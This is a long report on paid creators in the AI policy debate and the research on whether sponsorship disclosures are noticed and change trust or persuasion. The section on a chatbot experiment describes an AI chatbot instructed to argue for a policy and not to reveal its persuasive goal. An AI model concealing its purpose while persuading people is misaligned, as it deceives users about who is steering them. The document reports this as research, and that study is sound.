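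None of the four companies' policy pages gives the number of paid political posts by creators that the company has removed, or the share of those posts that creators had labelled. Those figures would show whether enforcement falls mainly on creators who disclose payment. There is no known case of a platform penalising a creator over paid advocacy about AI. Reporters' questions have sometimes had a quicker effect. Avery Cyrus, who has 9.5 million TikTok followers, received $25,000 from Porter's campaign for what appeared to be a single post, and the post disappeared after The New York Times asked about it.

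## Do viewers notice and understand disclosures?

Many viewers never notice disclosure labels, so a label that meets every platform's rules can still fail to inform them. Those who do notice a sponsor's name often learn little from it. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with ads by political parties, campaign groups and brands. None of the experiments below used a creator's video about AI policy, so the results apply to such videos only roughly.

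Persuasion knowledge is a viewer's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, together with the defences this can trigger. In *Examining the Impact of Source-product Congruence and Sponsorship Disclosure*, Lim and Zhang (2022) distinguish conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is the recognition itself, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which is the critical feelings that may follow. In their experiment with influencers' Instagram posts, a disclosure made people more likely to suspect an outside motive such as money, but no more resistant to the message.

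For a disclosure to have even that much effect, the viewer has to see it, read it, understand that someone paid, and connect the payment with a sponsor whose interests the viewer can identify. Megan Linke's followers could learn from her "ad" label only that someone had paid.

### Looking is not the same as reading

In 2018, Facebook changed its label on political ads to say who had paid. Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues tested the change in 2021 by tracking the eyes of 120 people who each saw one of three versions of the disclosure. People looked at the new label, but its wording did not help them understand who had paid for the ad.

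In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022) found much the same with 177 German students. Each student scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of six ordinary posts and one ad from a political party. The researchers then asked how many of the posts were sponsored.

| Label on the ad | Students | Looked at the label | Correctly answered "one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 103 | 36% | 10% |
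| "Sponsored – paid for by [party]" | 39 | 41% | 18% |
| The same words in a blue frame around the ad | 35 | 43% | 49% |

Chance could explain the differences in whether students looked at the label, but not the differences in whether they remembered the sponsorship. Sixteen students looked at the words "paid for by" in Facebook's usual position, and only three could say afterwards that one post was sponsored. When the same words were in the blue frame, 11 of the 15 students who looked at them could say so. A "look" in this study meant the eye rested on the label for at least 80 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough to read it.

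These groups are very small, and the answers include some luck. Six students who never looked directly at the framed label also answered correctly, either by guessing or because they had glimpsed it out of the corner of their eye. Jost and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with much better recall, in which 68% of participants remembered a "sponsored" label on a post.

Many people miss even a very obvious disclosure. Gordon, Stafford and Dommett (2024), in *A Cue to Trust?*, showed 611 people in the UK four ads for an invented party, each with a bright yellow banner identifying who had paid for it. Just under 53% remembered seeing that information, but so did 10% of another 611 people whose ads had no banner. The share who noticed the banner was therefore probably a little under half.

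In both these experiments, the advertiser had paid for the ad, so viewers who missed the label could still see who was behind it. A creator's post appears under the creator's own name, so viewers who miss the label may see no other sign that it has a sponsor.

For *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), researchers had 152 people scroll through a mock Instagram feed of 21 ordinary posts and eight brand ads, then showed them a replay of their own gaze and asked what they had been thinking. When explaining how they recognised ads, participants mentioned the product's presentation in the picture 178 times, the disclosure 95 times, brand logos used as profile pictures 81 times, and buttons such as "shop now" 77 times. A paid post about AI law usually lacks the other three cues, so viewers would have to rely almost entirely on the disclosure to recognise it as paid.

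In the same experiment, people who looked at the disclosure or the button early tended to spend less time on the rest of the post, which gives sponsors a reason to prefer a less noticeable label. Only 24 of 128 statistical tests showed a significant effect, but chance alone would have produced about six.

### Which words work best

"Ad", "sponsored" and "paid partnership" disclose the payment but not the sponsor, while "paid for by" followed by a name discloses both. Naming the sponsor seems to have had little effect by itself in either Facebook experiment, although the comparison between German students is less secure because the groups that saw each wording took part months apart. Adding the blue frame, without changing the wording, made a much bigger difference.

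None of these researchers compared "ad" with "paid partnership" on the same post, so their results cannot show which term viewers understand better. Viewers see both terms and several others. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, included a manual check of about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers used only a hashtag, such as "ad" or the German "Werbung", or a discount code in the description, without turning on the setting that adds TikTok's grey "Paid partnership" label at the bottom of the video. Disclosure varied even within a single account, and some influencers who skipped the label had hundreds of thousands of followers.

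Others turned the setting on but chose "Promotional content", a label meant for people advertising their own business. On a paid video about AI policy, that label would wrongly suggest that the creator is promoting herself rather than a sponsor's message. TikTok also sometimes displayed "Ad" in its app and "Sponsored" on its website for the same content. The auditors did not test viewers, but someone who sees four or five terms for much the same thing is unlikely to learn exactly what any of them means.

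### Where and when the disclosure appears

In the largest of these experiments, Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021, *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*) showed 2,424 people a Dutch trade union's video ad about the minimum wage with one of 17 labels or none. The written labels used large white letters on a black background and stayed up for ten seconds before, during or after the ad, but most people did not notice most of them.

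The disclosures that people did notice were more elaborate. Participants tended to notice two that were modelled on proposed EU and Irish laws and contained so much information that they needed two screens. A slight majority noticed a dial showing how narrowly the ad was targeted. Participants also noticed traffic lights that rated the ad's accuracy, although such a rating would be unlikely to show who funds a nonprofit.

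People who noticed a label better understood what the advertiser wanted, while those who missed it had similar attitudes to people who were shown no label. A later paper from the same group, *Shielding citizens?* (2024), reports an online experiment with 1,331 people in which two designs raised persuasion knowledge. One followed the EU's Digital Services Act and the other the Honest Ads Act, a proposed American law. Written notices can therefore work, but a "#ad" in the caption under a TikTok video is far less prominent than ten seconds of large white text.

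*Reading the Fine Print?* (Lesenyie, 2016) found that people remembered the sponsor of a ballot-measure ad equally well whether the sponsor's name appeared in the first five seconds or the last five. That result probably does not carry over to a social media feed, because participants in an experiment generally sit through the ad, whereas someone scrolling may leave before the end. For short videos, the advice of Federal Trade Commission staff to disclose early is therefore sounder.

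None of these experiments tested spoken disclosures, which the commission's staff also recommend, so the argument for them relies on common sense. A creator who discloses both aloud and in the caption, as Shaka Smith did for Tom Steyer, can reach both people who listen without reading and people who watch without sound.

### How much attention people pay in a real feed

The students in the German experiment looked at the party's ad for almost 14 seconds on average, and participants in the Instagram experiment looked at each sponsored post for about 7.5 seconds. *Blending in or standing out?* cites industry estimates that people look at the average phone ad for less than 2.2 seconds, and that a brand has about 1.7 seconds to catch someone's attention before they scroll on. If those estimates are right, people in the laboratory looked at ads for roughly three to eight times as long as they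 would have at home.

When people view a post more briefly than they would in a laboratory, the label loses the most attention. In the German study, participants who looked at the label spent between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds on it. Someone who looks at a whole post for two seconds is unlikely to spend most of that time on the label. Laboratory participants also know they are being studied, and the German students knew that the researchers were recording their gaze.

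The industry estimates come from marketing firms and describe brand ads, which people often want to skip. Followers who enjoy a creator may watch for much longer, and people who chose to watch SciShow's episode about AI presumably watched several minutes of it. The laboratory figures are therefore probably far too high for a short post scrolled past by someone who doesn't follow the creator, and more accurate for a long video by a favourite presenter.

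Lesenyie (2024) writes in *Ads and Editorials* that a disclosure is useful to voters only if they are paying attention, the disclosure is visible, and they recognise the donors. Laboratory studies commonly meet at least two of these conditions, but an ordinary creator's post may meet none.

### What viewers learn from an unfamiliar name

A viewer who does read "Paid for by Build American AI" gets a fair idea of what the group wants, but can't tell from the name that it has ties to an AI investment firm and an AI company's president. "Protect What's Human" is vaguer, since a church, a musicians' union or a nurses' association could plausibly use that slogan. Many viewers who traced it to the Future of Life Institute would then have to look up the institute.

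Political groups often choose names that sound like a gathering of ordinary citizens. *Reading the Fine Print*, a journal article by Lesenyie, gives "Californians Against Higher Taxes" as an example and describes such groups as typically formed for a single campaign. Voters have no record by which to judge them. In the experiments Lesenyie summarised in 2016, ads that disclosed only such a name mostly had the same effect as ads with no disclosure, and unknown groups were as persuasive as respected ones. In an experiment described in Lesenyie's later paper, people who liked the National Rifle Association found an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America, just as persuasive.

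People do not treat an unknown name as a warning, although one theory predicts that they will doubt a speaker if they can find no reason to trust them. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested this theory in Britain in *Online political adverts*. They took real Facebook ads and changed only the source, so that the same ad appeared to come from the Labour Party, the Conservative Party or a group with no obvious party affiliation. They analysed the answers of 201 party supporters in the first experiment, and a second experiment with 404 people confirmed the main results.

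Party supporters trusted an ad about one point more on a seven-point scale when it appeared to come from their own party than when it appeared to come from the opposing one. An apparently neutral name avoided much of that loss of trust. One ad, about investment in shipbuilding, really came from Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to Labour through a trade union. Conservatives trusted it less under Labour's name, but they trusted it as much under the group's name as under their own party's. However, they trusted an ad about climate change no more under the name "Atmospheric Rescue" than under Labour's. Knowing more about politics did not change how people reacted to the names.

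A sponsor's name can also mislead people. Two law professors, Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia, tested this in *We Give Laws a Bad Name* and described the work in Salon's *Don’t trust the name on the PAC* (2026). More than 650 people rated four proposed laws, learned which political committee sponsored each one, and rated the laws again. Left-leaning participants who favoured a law to speed up rights for refugee workers rated it much lower after learning that its sponsor was called "Building the Wall", even though they had the law's text. An accurate name, "Humane Treatment of Migrants", did not significantly change their ratings. The strongest partisans changed their ratings most.

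By that standard, the names in the AI dispute are fairly accurate, since Build American AI wants more AI built in America and ControlAI wants AI controlled. The British results are therefore the better guide to how these names affect viewers. The names show which way each group leans on AI but, like Keep Britain Afloat's, hide ties that might put some viewers off. A left-leaning parent might react differently to "Build American AI" than to the name of the investment firm behind it. The comparison is loose, though, because Stafford and colleagues studied party loyalty, and opinion on AI follows party lines less closely.

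Governments cannot easily require more revealing names. Montana required political committees to choose names that identified the economic or special interest of most of their contributors. A federal court struck down the law in 2020 because it dictated how groups must present the information as well as what they must disclose.

Naming the donors would tell viewers more, and Lesenyie (2016) concluded that it can help people who know little about an issue make better decisions. But viewers may not know what the donors stand for, just as they may not know what the sponsor stands for. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2024), in *Heuristic Projection*, question whether voters interpret interest groups' endorsements correctly. In their example, a politician's 100% rating from Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group, should put off a voter who wants more redistribution, but only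 a voter who already knows what the group stands for would realize this. Likewise, "Andreessen Horowitz" or "Jaan Tallinn" in a caption would help only viewers who already know each donor's interests in AI.

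## Do disclosures change trust and persuasion?

Viewers who notice a disclosure usually trust the message a little less. Whether they also change their opinion seems to depend on how much new information the disclosure gives them. Most of the evidence comes from brand advertising, and the most informative recent political experiment used a chatbot, so any estimate for a creator's video about AI policy is rough.

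Disclosing that a creator was paid can affect trust in the creator, trust in the message, opinion on the policy and behaviour, but these don't have to change together. Suppose a mother follows a creator who posts about family life, and she learns that a nonprofit paid for a video on building AI in America. She might trust the creator less, or still trust the creator but doubt the video. She might not share the video, or she might share it to complain about it. Her view on whether Congress should override state AI laws might or might not change. She could feel let down by the creator and still think that fifty sets of state rules are a bad idea, because the argument seemed sound.

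### Pooled results from advertising

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure. The papers covered television product placement, blogs and social media posts, and had almost 279,000 participants in total. The meta-analysis reports each effect as a correlation, which is zero if disclosure made no difference and negative if it lowered people's scores.

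The last column below uses each correlation to estimate roughly how often a randomly chosen person who saw no disclosure would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person who saw one. If disclosure had no effect, this would happen half the time. The estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | How often the person who saw no disclosure scores higher |
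|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the creator or platform | −0.054 | 53% |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.132 | 57% |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.108 | 56% |
| Intention to buy or otherwise support the brand | −0.023 | 51% |

Only the results for credibility and the brand are statistically significant at the 5% level. Disclosures had a larger effect on whether people understood that someone was trying to persuade them. On that measure, a person who saw a disclosure would score higher than a person who didn't about 65% of the time. Many people evidently recognised the persuasion without thinking less of anyone for it.

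The credibility measure combines trust in the speaker with trust in the message, so it can't show which falls more. Opinion of the brand is the closest match to opinion on a policy, but a poor one, because many people already have a view on AI and jobs, whereas they often have no view of a new shampoo before they see the advertisement.

The results varied widely around the pooled averages. The correlation between disclosure and credibility was −0.232 in American samples (63% in the last column) and −0.031 elsewhere. Results differed even more by timing. The correlation was −0.423 when the disclosure came after the content, but there was almost no loss of credibility when it came during the content. These comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways, and only 15 of the 82 credibility results involved a disclosure after the content. Still, it makes sense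 that people would feel deceived if they learned about a payment after taking the message at face value.

If so, a creator risks more by hiding a payment than by disclosing it. The Shade Room added a note to its post about Tom Steyer six days after publishing it. It may have lost more trust among followers who saw the note than it would have by labeling the post on the first day. However, the experiments tested notices shown just after the content, not a newspaper report weeks later.

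Lim and Zhang found that disclosing the sponsorship did not make the Instagram advertisements in their experiment less effective, but people resisted the message more when the influencer's expertise didn't match the product. They also cite a finance ministry that hired over 50 influencers to promote its 2018 budget process. Critics complained that the posts seemed out of place and insincere because the influencers knew little about finance. On this evidence, Build American AI's family creators might have met some resistance on AI policy whether or not their posts were labeled "ad".

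### What a chatbot experiment adds

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much people need to know before a disclosure changes their opinion on a policy. They had 1,500 British adults talk to an AI chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and told all of them that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after.

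The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied the disclosure. One group saw none, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method of persuasion and an order not to reveal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on average without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label, which was no real difference. With the instructions, it rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

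The AI label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. They learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of the participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages about four public policies. Participants in that experiment read an AI-generated message and were told that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it.

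The word "ad" on a creator's video is more informative than an AI label on a chatbot, because followers often can't tell that someone paid for the video. But the third group's disclosure went well beyond "ad" and corresponds to the last of the four facts, the sponsor's control over the content. An equivalent for Build American AI's China campaign would be a video that showed the brief on screen, including its sample wording. None of the American, European or platform rules on paid posts would require that.

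Such a video may have a smaller effect for several reasons. The chatbot's instructions included an order to conceal its purpose, which is more damning than a list of talking points, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that order from that of the other instructions. Participants also had no attachment to the chatbot, whereas followers may make excuses for a creator they like. Finally, the researchers chose issues on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier study.

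Participants in the experiment who read the chatbot's instructions rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative, although they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A sponsor might therefore have more to lose from full disclosure than the creator does. Disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, but participants who had read that it was instructed to persuade them still moved 6 points towards its position.

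### From people who notice to everyone who watches

Nearly everyone in the chatbot experiment noticed the label, which almost never happens with a creator's post. If a disclosure affects only the people who notice it, then

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice.

The full disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure. If 97.8% of people noticed it, the same share that noticed the shorter label, the effect on those who noticed was about 7 points (6.8 ÷ 0.978).

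Suppose a sponsor put the same information in small print that only 18% of viewers took in. That was the share of German students who could say that one post in their feed was sponsored when its label read "paid for by" a party. The disclosure would then reduce persuasion by an average of 0.18 × 7, or about 1.3 points, from 12.6 to 11.3. That is a reduction of a tenth instead of a half. A blue frame raised the students' figure to 49%. At that rate, the same wording would reduce persuasion by an average of 3.4 points, nearly three times as much.

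The formula assumes that people who miss a disclosure react as if there were none, which is reasonable and fits the results of the Dutch experiment on a trade union's video. Assuming that the effect on those who notice stays the same is less safe, because the few people who read small print may be unusually attentive or suspicious and may react more strongly than the average person would. For the same reason, researchers can't measure a label's effect just by comparing viewers who noticed it with viewers who didn't.

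The formula also helps explain why so many experiments find no significant effect. A 1.3-point effect in the chatbot experiment would be less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, and researchers would need roughly 7,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The German study had 177 people altogether. A small study with a realistic label is therefore likely to find no significant effect even if everyone who read the label changed their mind considerably.

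Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies and found that few people noticed the disclosures, but those who noticed them recognised the persuasion. The findings on attitudes and purchase intentions were inconclusive.

Although the average effect is only 1.3 points, viewers who read the disclosure get its full benefit, and those who don't are no worse off. But a regulator who wants the public as a whole to allow for a sponsor's interest will achieve very little with a label that most people miss.

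### Revealing the donors

Two American experiments on attack advertisements tested the effect of disclosing the third of the four facts, who funds the sponsor. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an outside group's attack on a candidate. Those who were also told about the financial interests behind the attack tended to discount it. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, and that revealing the groups' donors reduced this advantage.

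These results fit the British finding that a message can attract less distrust under a neutral-sounding name than under a party's name. Viewers can't hold an unknown group's reputation against it, but they can judge it by its donors once those are named. Both American experiments measured opinions of candidates, however, and disclosure may affect policy arguments differently. Viewers who learn that an AI investor paid for a video about state AI laws have reason to doubt the creator's choice of evidence, just as they have reason to doubt an attack on a candidate paid for by a rich donor, but they can still judge whether fifty sets of rules would burden a bakery.

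Naming donors can also help a sponsor. A viewer who admires Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy may trust a safety group more on learning that he supports it, and a viewer who has made money on technology shares may react the same way to support from Andreessen Horowitz. Viewers who have heard of neither probably won't react. None of these experiments named an AI company or an AI safety donor as the funder, so they can't show which side of the AI dispute would lose more from disclosure.

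### How much creators persuade

A disclosure can only undo persuasion that would otherwise have happened. The best evidence on how much creators persuade comes from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American election campaign. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December.

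One group received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. Another received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly posted about other things and only occasionally discussed public issues. A third was directed to creators who almost never mentioned politics, and a control group received no recommendations. To make sure people watched, the researchers paid some of them $20 for each quiz they passed, with up to nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each creator, or about 55 to 75 in all.

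Participants who were given quizzes and followed either kind of progressive creator moved left on policy. Around the election, they differed from followers of the non-political creators by about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also shifted their charitable donations towards liberal causes by around 10 percentage points. Part of the difference in opinions came from followers of the non-political creators becoming more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led them to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there.

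These effects are modest, but Chmel and colleagues point out that they exceed those of typical campaign outreach and partisan media. They also came from months of viewing, so they are weak evidence of what a single $5,000 video can do.

The creators who seldom discussed politics had about as much effect on policy opinions as the political ones, although they made far fewer political videos, so each of those videos probably had more effect. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt connected to the creators they followed. These findings support recruiting creators from outside politics, as both sides in the AI dispute have done. Build American AI recruited creators who post about family life, and the Frame Fellowship took on someone from BookTok.

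This seems to conflict with Lim and Zhang's finding that people resist an influencer who steps outside their expertise. The difference may be that followers in the field experiment had months to get to know the creators, while participants in a short experiment on Instagram posts had only the post to judge. The finance ministry's influencers also took up the same unfamiliar subject all at once.

The mostly apolitical creators in the experiment were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, and each made around ten videos on subjects such as climate change and public health as part of the fellowship. Chmel and colleagues did not test disclosure, since they did not compare followers who knew about the fellowship with followers who didn't. If trust makes these creators persuasive, a disclosure that damages trust should also make them less persuasive, and creators who rarely discuss politics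 may have the most to lose. This inference is plausible, and researchers could test it fairly easily by telling a random half of the participants about the fellowship.

The creators influenced behaviour less than opinion. They had no detectable effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activities. In *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (2025), Merz and von Sikorski report that influencers' messages made people more willing to take political action, in two experiments and a field study with 2,960 participants in total. The two findings are compatible because people often don't act on their intentions.

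### Likes, comments and sharing

Creators often worry that a label will reduce engagement, which helps determine what sponsors will pay them. For *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) collected just over a million posts from 2010 to 2022 by 400 creators in the United States, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. Half of the creators had more than 500,000 followers, and most of the others had close to that many.

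Bertaglia and colleagues trained a program to find advertisements that creators had not labelled, using the captions of labelled ones with the labels removed. It flagged 123,600 posts. Labelled advertisements received an average of 56,300 likes and comments, compared with 52,000 for the unlabelled ones. Posts that were not advertisements generally received more engagement than either. The researchers conclude that followers engage less with advertising, but that labelling it properly does not reduce engagement any further.

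That conclusion holds less well in individual countries. Labelled advertisements did better than unlabelled ones in Brazil, about as well in the Netherlands, and worse in Germany and the United States. The pooled average also depends on which accounts use labels, because a creator with 20 million followers gets far more likes than one with 500,000, with or without a label. The overall figures therefore offer only limited reassurance to an American creator deciding whether to label a post.

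The program also missed 73 of 224 unlabelled advertisements when the researchers tested it on American posts that students had sorted by hand. Some posts it flagged in the full collection were presumably by people who simply liked a product. And creators chose which posts to label, so the labelled and unlabelled advertisements may have differed in other ways.

An earlier study by Ershov and Mitchell, which Bertaglia and colleagues cite, was less reassuring. It found that engagement with disclosed posts fell substantially after Germany tightened its disclosure requirements. Studying a change in the law reduces the problem of self-selection, because the change affects many creators at once, whether or not they wanted to disclose. But other things could also have changed at the same time, such as how Instagram ranks posts.

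Likes and comments are also a poor measure of trust, because an angry comment counts the same as an admiring one. The Instagram study did not include shares, but Boerman, Willemsen and Van der Aa (2017) measured people's intentions to share Facebook posts in an experiment. A "sponsored" label on a celebrity's post helped people recognise it as advertising, which made them more distrustful and less inclined to share it. However, the experiment did not measure actual sharing, and the posts were about brands. A follower who refuses to share a paid recommendation for shoes might still share a paid video that supports her side in an argument about AI.

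### What people say about paid creators

In the Rainey Center's July 2026 survey, 48% of American voters opposed letting campaigns pay creators, even with disclosure, while 18% supported it. Half of the voters said they trusted political information from influencers less than that from national news organisations, and 15% said they trusted it more.

Voters were answering a question about what the rules should be, so their answers don't establish that a disclosed payment would put off about half of a creator's audience. Someone can want a practice banned and still find a particular video convincing, especially if it comes from a creator she likes and she never sees the label.

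In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 73.7% wanted political campaigns to always disclose when they had used AI to write or edit a message. Yet AI labels made no difference to persuasion in either of the experiments described above. People may want a label because they think they are entitled to know, whether or not they would act on it. That is a good reason to require a label, but public support for one doesn't predict its effect.

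People also can't reliably judge what has persuaded them. Only 13% of voters surveyed by the Rainey Center said they had ever changed their mind on a political or social issue because of a creator they originally followed for something else, such as cooking or sport. That figure could be too low, because opinions can shift gradually without people noticing. Participants in the field experiment shifted slightly over several months, and few would have been likely to describe this as changing their mind. The figure could also be too high, because some of the 13% might have changed their minds anyway.

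To measure a disclosure's effect, researchers have to show the same video to two randomly assigned groups, add the disclosure for one, and compare their opinions afterwards. A survey can't replace that comparison, even with a large sample.

### When disclosure backfires

A disclosure can make a creator seem more honest. The experimental study *Influencer marketing* deals with creators who disclose sponsorship and explain why they accept it. A science presenter might say, "A foundation paid for this video, because ordinary ads don't cover a month of research." Many viewers would find that candid and like the presenter better for it.

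The pooled evidence somewhat supports the idea that candour protects credibility. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues combined, disclosures that used the word "advertising" barely reduced credibility, while other disclosures clearly reduced it. Only six results involved that word, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If candour does protect credibility, creators have less reason to fear being open about payment, but viewers benefit less, because a presenter who is honest about being paid may still have left out half of the evidence.

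Disclosure may also affect what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some participants estimate the value of jars of coins from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen them more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't disclose it. The people they advised allowed for the conflict of interest, but not by enough, and ended up with worse estimates than if they had not been told.

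Some advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Others may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. A creator could reason either way. For example, once "ad" is on the screen, reading a sponsor's line about being worried for the family's data may seem less like lying, because everybody knows what an advertisement is.

Creators have more to lose than the advisers in the game, who dealt with strangers and had no following to protect. Many creators also don't choose how far to exaggerate, because the sponsor supplies the wording. The risk of exaggeration is probably greatest when a creator writes her own script and earns more for a bigger audience, as under Explainable's payment scale. Explainable said it would check drafts for accuracy, which could catch some of the exaggeration, but a reviewer who works for the sponsor has little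 reason to object to exaggeration that helps the cause.

Suspicion can also fall on unpaid creators, partly because people misremember seeing labels. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of the participants who saw no label later said that they had seen one. Viewers who have seen many "ad" labels on posts about AI may likewise falsely remember one on an unpaid creator's post.

Overuse of labels would make this worse. Bertaglia and colleagues describe how some German courts held that influencers should label all their posts as advertising because the accounts themselves were commercial. Germany's highest civil court clarified the rules in 2021. If every post carries a label, honest creators look paid, and viewers can't use labels to tell which posts a sponsor bought.

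Too few labels cause a different problem. If viewers believe that creators always disclose payments, they will take an unlabelled post as sincere, so a creator who hides a payment benefits from other creators' honesty. Once a leak shows that many creators were working from one brief, viewers may start to doubt anyone who makes the same argument. In the dispute over Florida's data-centre bill, nobody could show whether the seven similar posts were paid for. A conservative who opposed the bill for her own reasons and gave the same warnings about energy bills could not have proved that she wasn't part of a campaign.

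## What should a funded creator disclose?

A creator who takes money to argue about AI policy should disclose the payment, the sponsor, the sponsor's funders and the sponsor's control in the post itself. This rarely takes more than two sentences. American law seldom requires any of it when the sponsor is a nonprofit and the post names no candidate, so disclosure depends mostly on contracts, professional habits and the creator's judgement.

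### Voluntary standards

The advertising industry trains creators to disclose. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Institute for Responsible Influence Launches Certification Program to Advance Transparency* (2026) announced a voluntary certificate in April. Creators must watch training videos, pass an exam and sign a pledge before they can display a seal, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). The training may cover the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, so certified creators should know how to make a disclosure hard to miss. But the programme is about truth in advertising, and the seal doesn't tell viewers whether anyone paid for a given video.

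Agencies that handle political work leave more to the creator. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content* says it is "up to individual content creators if and how they disclose" political deals. It adds that most of its clients supply disclosure hashtags and that no organisation should press a creator to stay silent. That is decent advice, but the creator usually has the least power in the deal, and one who hopes for another job will hesitate to add a label the client did not suggest.

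People First's *Paying Creators Isn't the Problem. Hiding It Is* (2026) argues that campaigns shouldn't be embarrassed about paying creators, since they already pay canvassers, photographers and pollsters. The comparison with canvassers is a good argument for labels, because a canvasser on the doorstep is plainly working for a campaign, while viewers may not realize that a woman who usually posts recipes is doing the same unless she says so. The agency's own terms treat the sponsor's identity as confidential outside approved content, which is hard to reconcile with its headline.

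Educational YouTube channels have long named their sponsors aloud, usually in a separate segment. Kurzgesagt, a German animation channel, also publishes its sources so viewers can check the argument. Naming the sponsor works well when the sponsor sells something unrelated to the video. But in 2021 Veritasium released a video, sponsored by the driverless car operator Waymo, arguing that people should want driverless cars on the road. Viewers could learn that Waymo had paid, but not how much the company had shaped the argument. The YouTuber Tom Nicholas published a long critique accusing the channel of making propaganda.

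Journalists handle the question of control better. The Guardian labels work "supported by" a funder when its editors keep control, and "paid for by" when it produces the material to an advertiser's brief. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to refuse fees, gifts and free travel that could compromise them, and to disclose conflicts they can't avoid. Member newsrooms of the Institute for Nonprofit News must publicly name donors who give $5,000 or more a year. Under that last rule, Build American AI and Public First Action would have to publish names they can now keep private.

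### Chorus and the secrecy clause

In August 2025, Wired published an investigation by Taylor Lorenz into the Chorus Creator Incubator Program, which offered Democratic-aligned creators up to $8,000 a month. Chorus told creators that more than 90 would take part. The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal 501(c)(4) nonprofit. According to The Daily Signal's *Left-Wing Dark Money Outfit Accused of Trying to Buy Social Media Influencers*, Chorus's founders were Stuart Perelmuter, who had started a marketing agency for left-leaning causes, and the YouTuber Brian Tyler Cohen.

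Creators told Wired that they would lose their place and their income if they even acknowledged belonging to the programme. The column *How the Democrats keep copying the MAGA influencer playbook (and failing)* adds that the contracts gave Chorus control of participants' interview bookings and limited what they could say about other creators and about politicians it had not approved. The Daily Signal quotes a milder secrecy clause, under which participants could not publicise the relationship without consent. That clause still lets the sponsor decide what the audience learns. A participant who obeyed it and never got consent would disclose none of the four facts, whereas Build American AI's lifestyle creators at least wrote "ad".

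The arrangement also took advantage of gaps in election law. Wired reported that a lawyer working with Chorus told creators on a call that running the programme through a nonprofit avoided "paid for by" disclaimers and kept their names out of federal election reports.

Aaron Parnas, a creator who covers political news, had not commented to Lorenz before publication. He later told his followers, in a video described by the Columbia Journalism Review, that "the point of it was to mentor smaller creators" so they could grow and earn money. Chorus and its defenders denied controlling what participants posted. Both replies may be true, and mentoring is a reasonable thing to pay for, but neither explains the secrecy. If nobody else was writing their posts, participants could have named the funder and said so in the same sentence.

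*Chorus Drama* (2025), a claim-by-claim check of Lorenz's article, found that Wired had added some replies from the lawyer, Graham Wilson, a day after publication but appeared to have left the original claims unchanged. The House Oversight Committee also investigated the case. Its Republican majority had an obvious interest in embarrassing Democrats, but the committee's *Creator Collective Inquiry* (2026) quotes the Sixteen Thirty Fund as confirming that Chorus was one of its projects and "not an independent legal entity". So even a post labelled "paid for by Chorus" would have named a programme and not the organisation that held the money.

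Lorenz's own funding then came up. Lorenz was one of six journalists in the summer 2025 cohort of a residency run by the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that pays residents a monthly stipend for six months. Omidyar said that residents keep full editorial control and that none of the programme's money came through the Sixteen Thirty Fund. On those terms, the residency was very different from a contract with a secrecy clause, but readers of an article about who pays political commentators would still want to know about it.

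### Hard cases

Lorenz's residency is an example of a grant with no script. The funder's choice of creator and the creator's hope of renewal can still influence the work, so the creator should name the funder whenever the work touches the funder's cause, and can fairly add that the funder had no say in the content. If true, "The Future of Life Institute funds this series but doesn't see episodes before you do" would cover both points. The creator need not mention the grant in a video on an unrelated subject, such as volcanoes.

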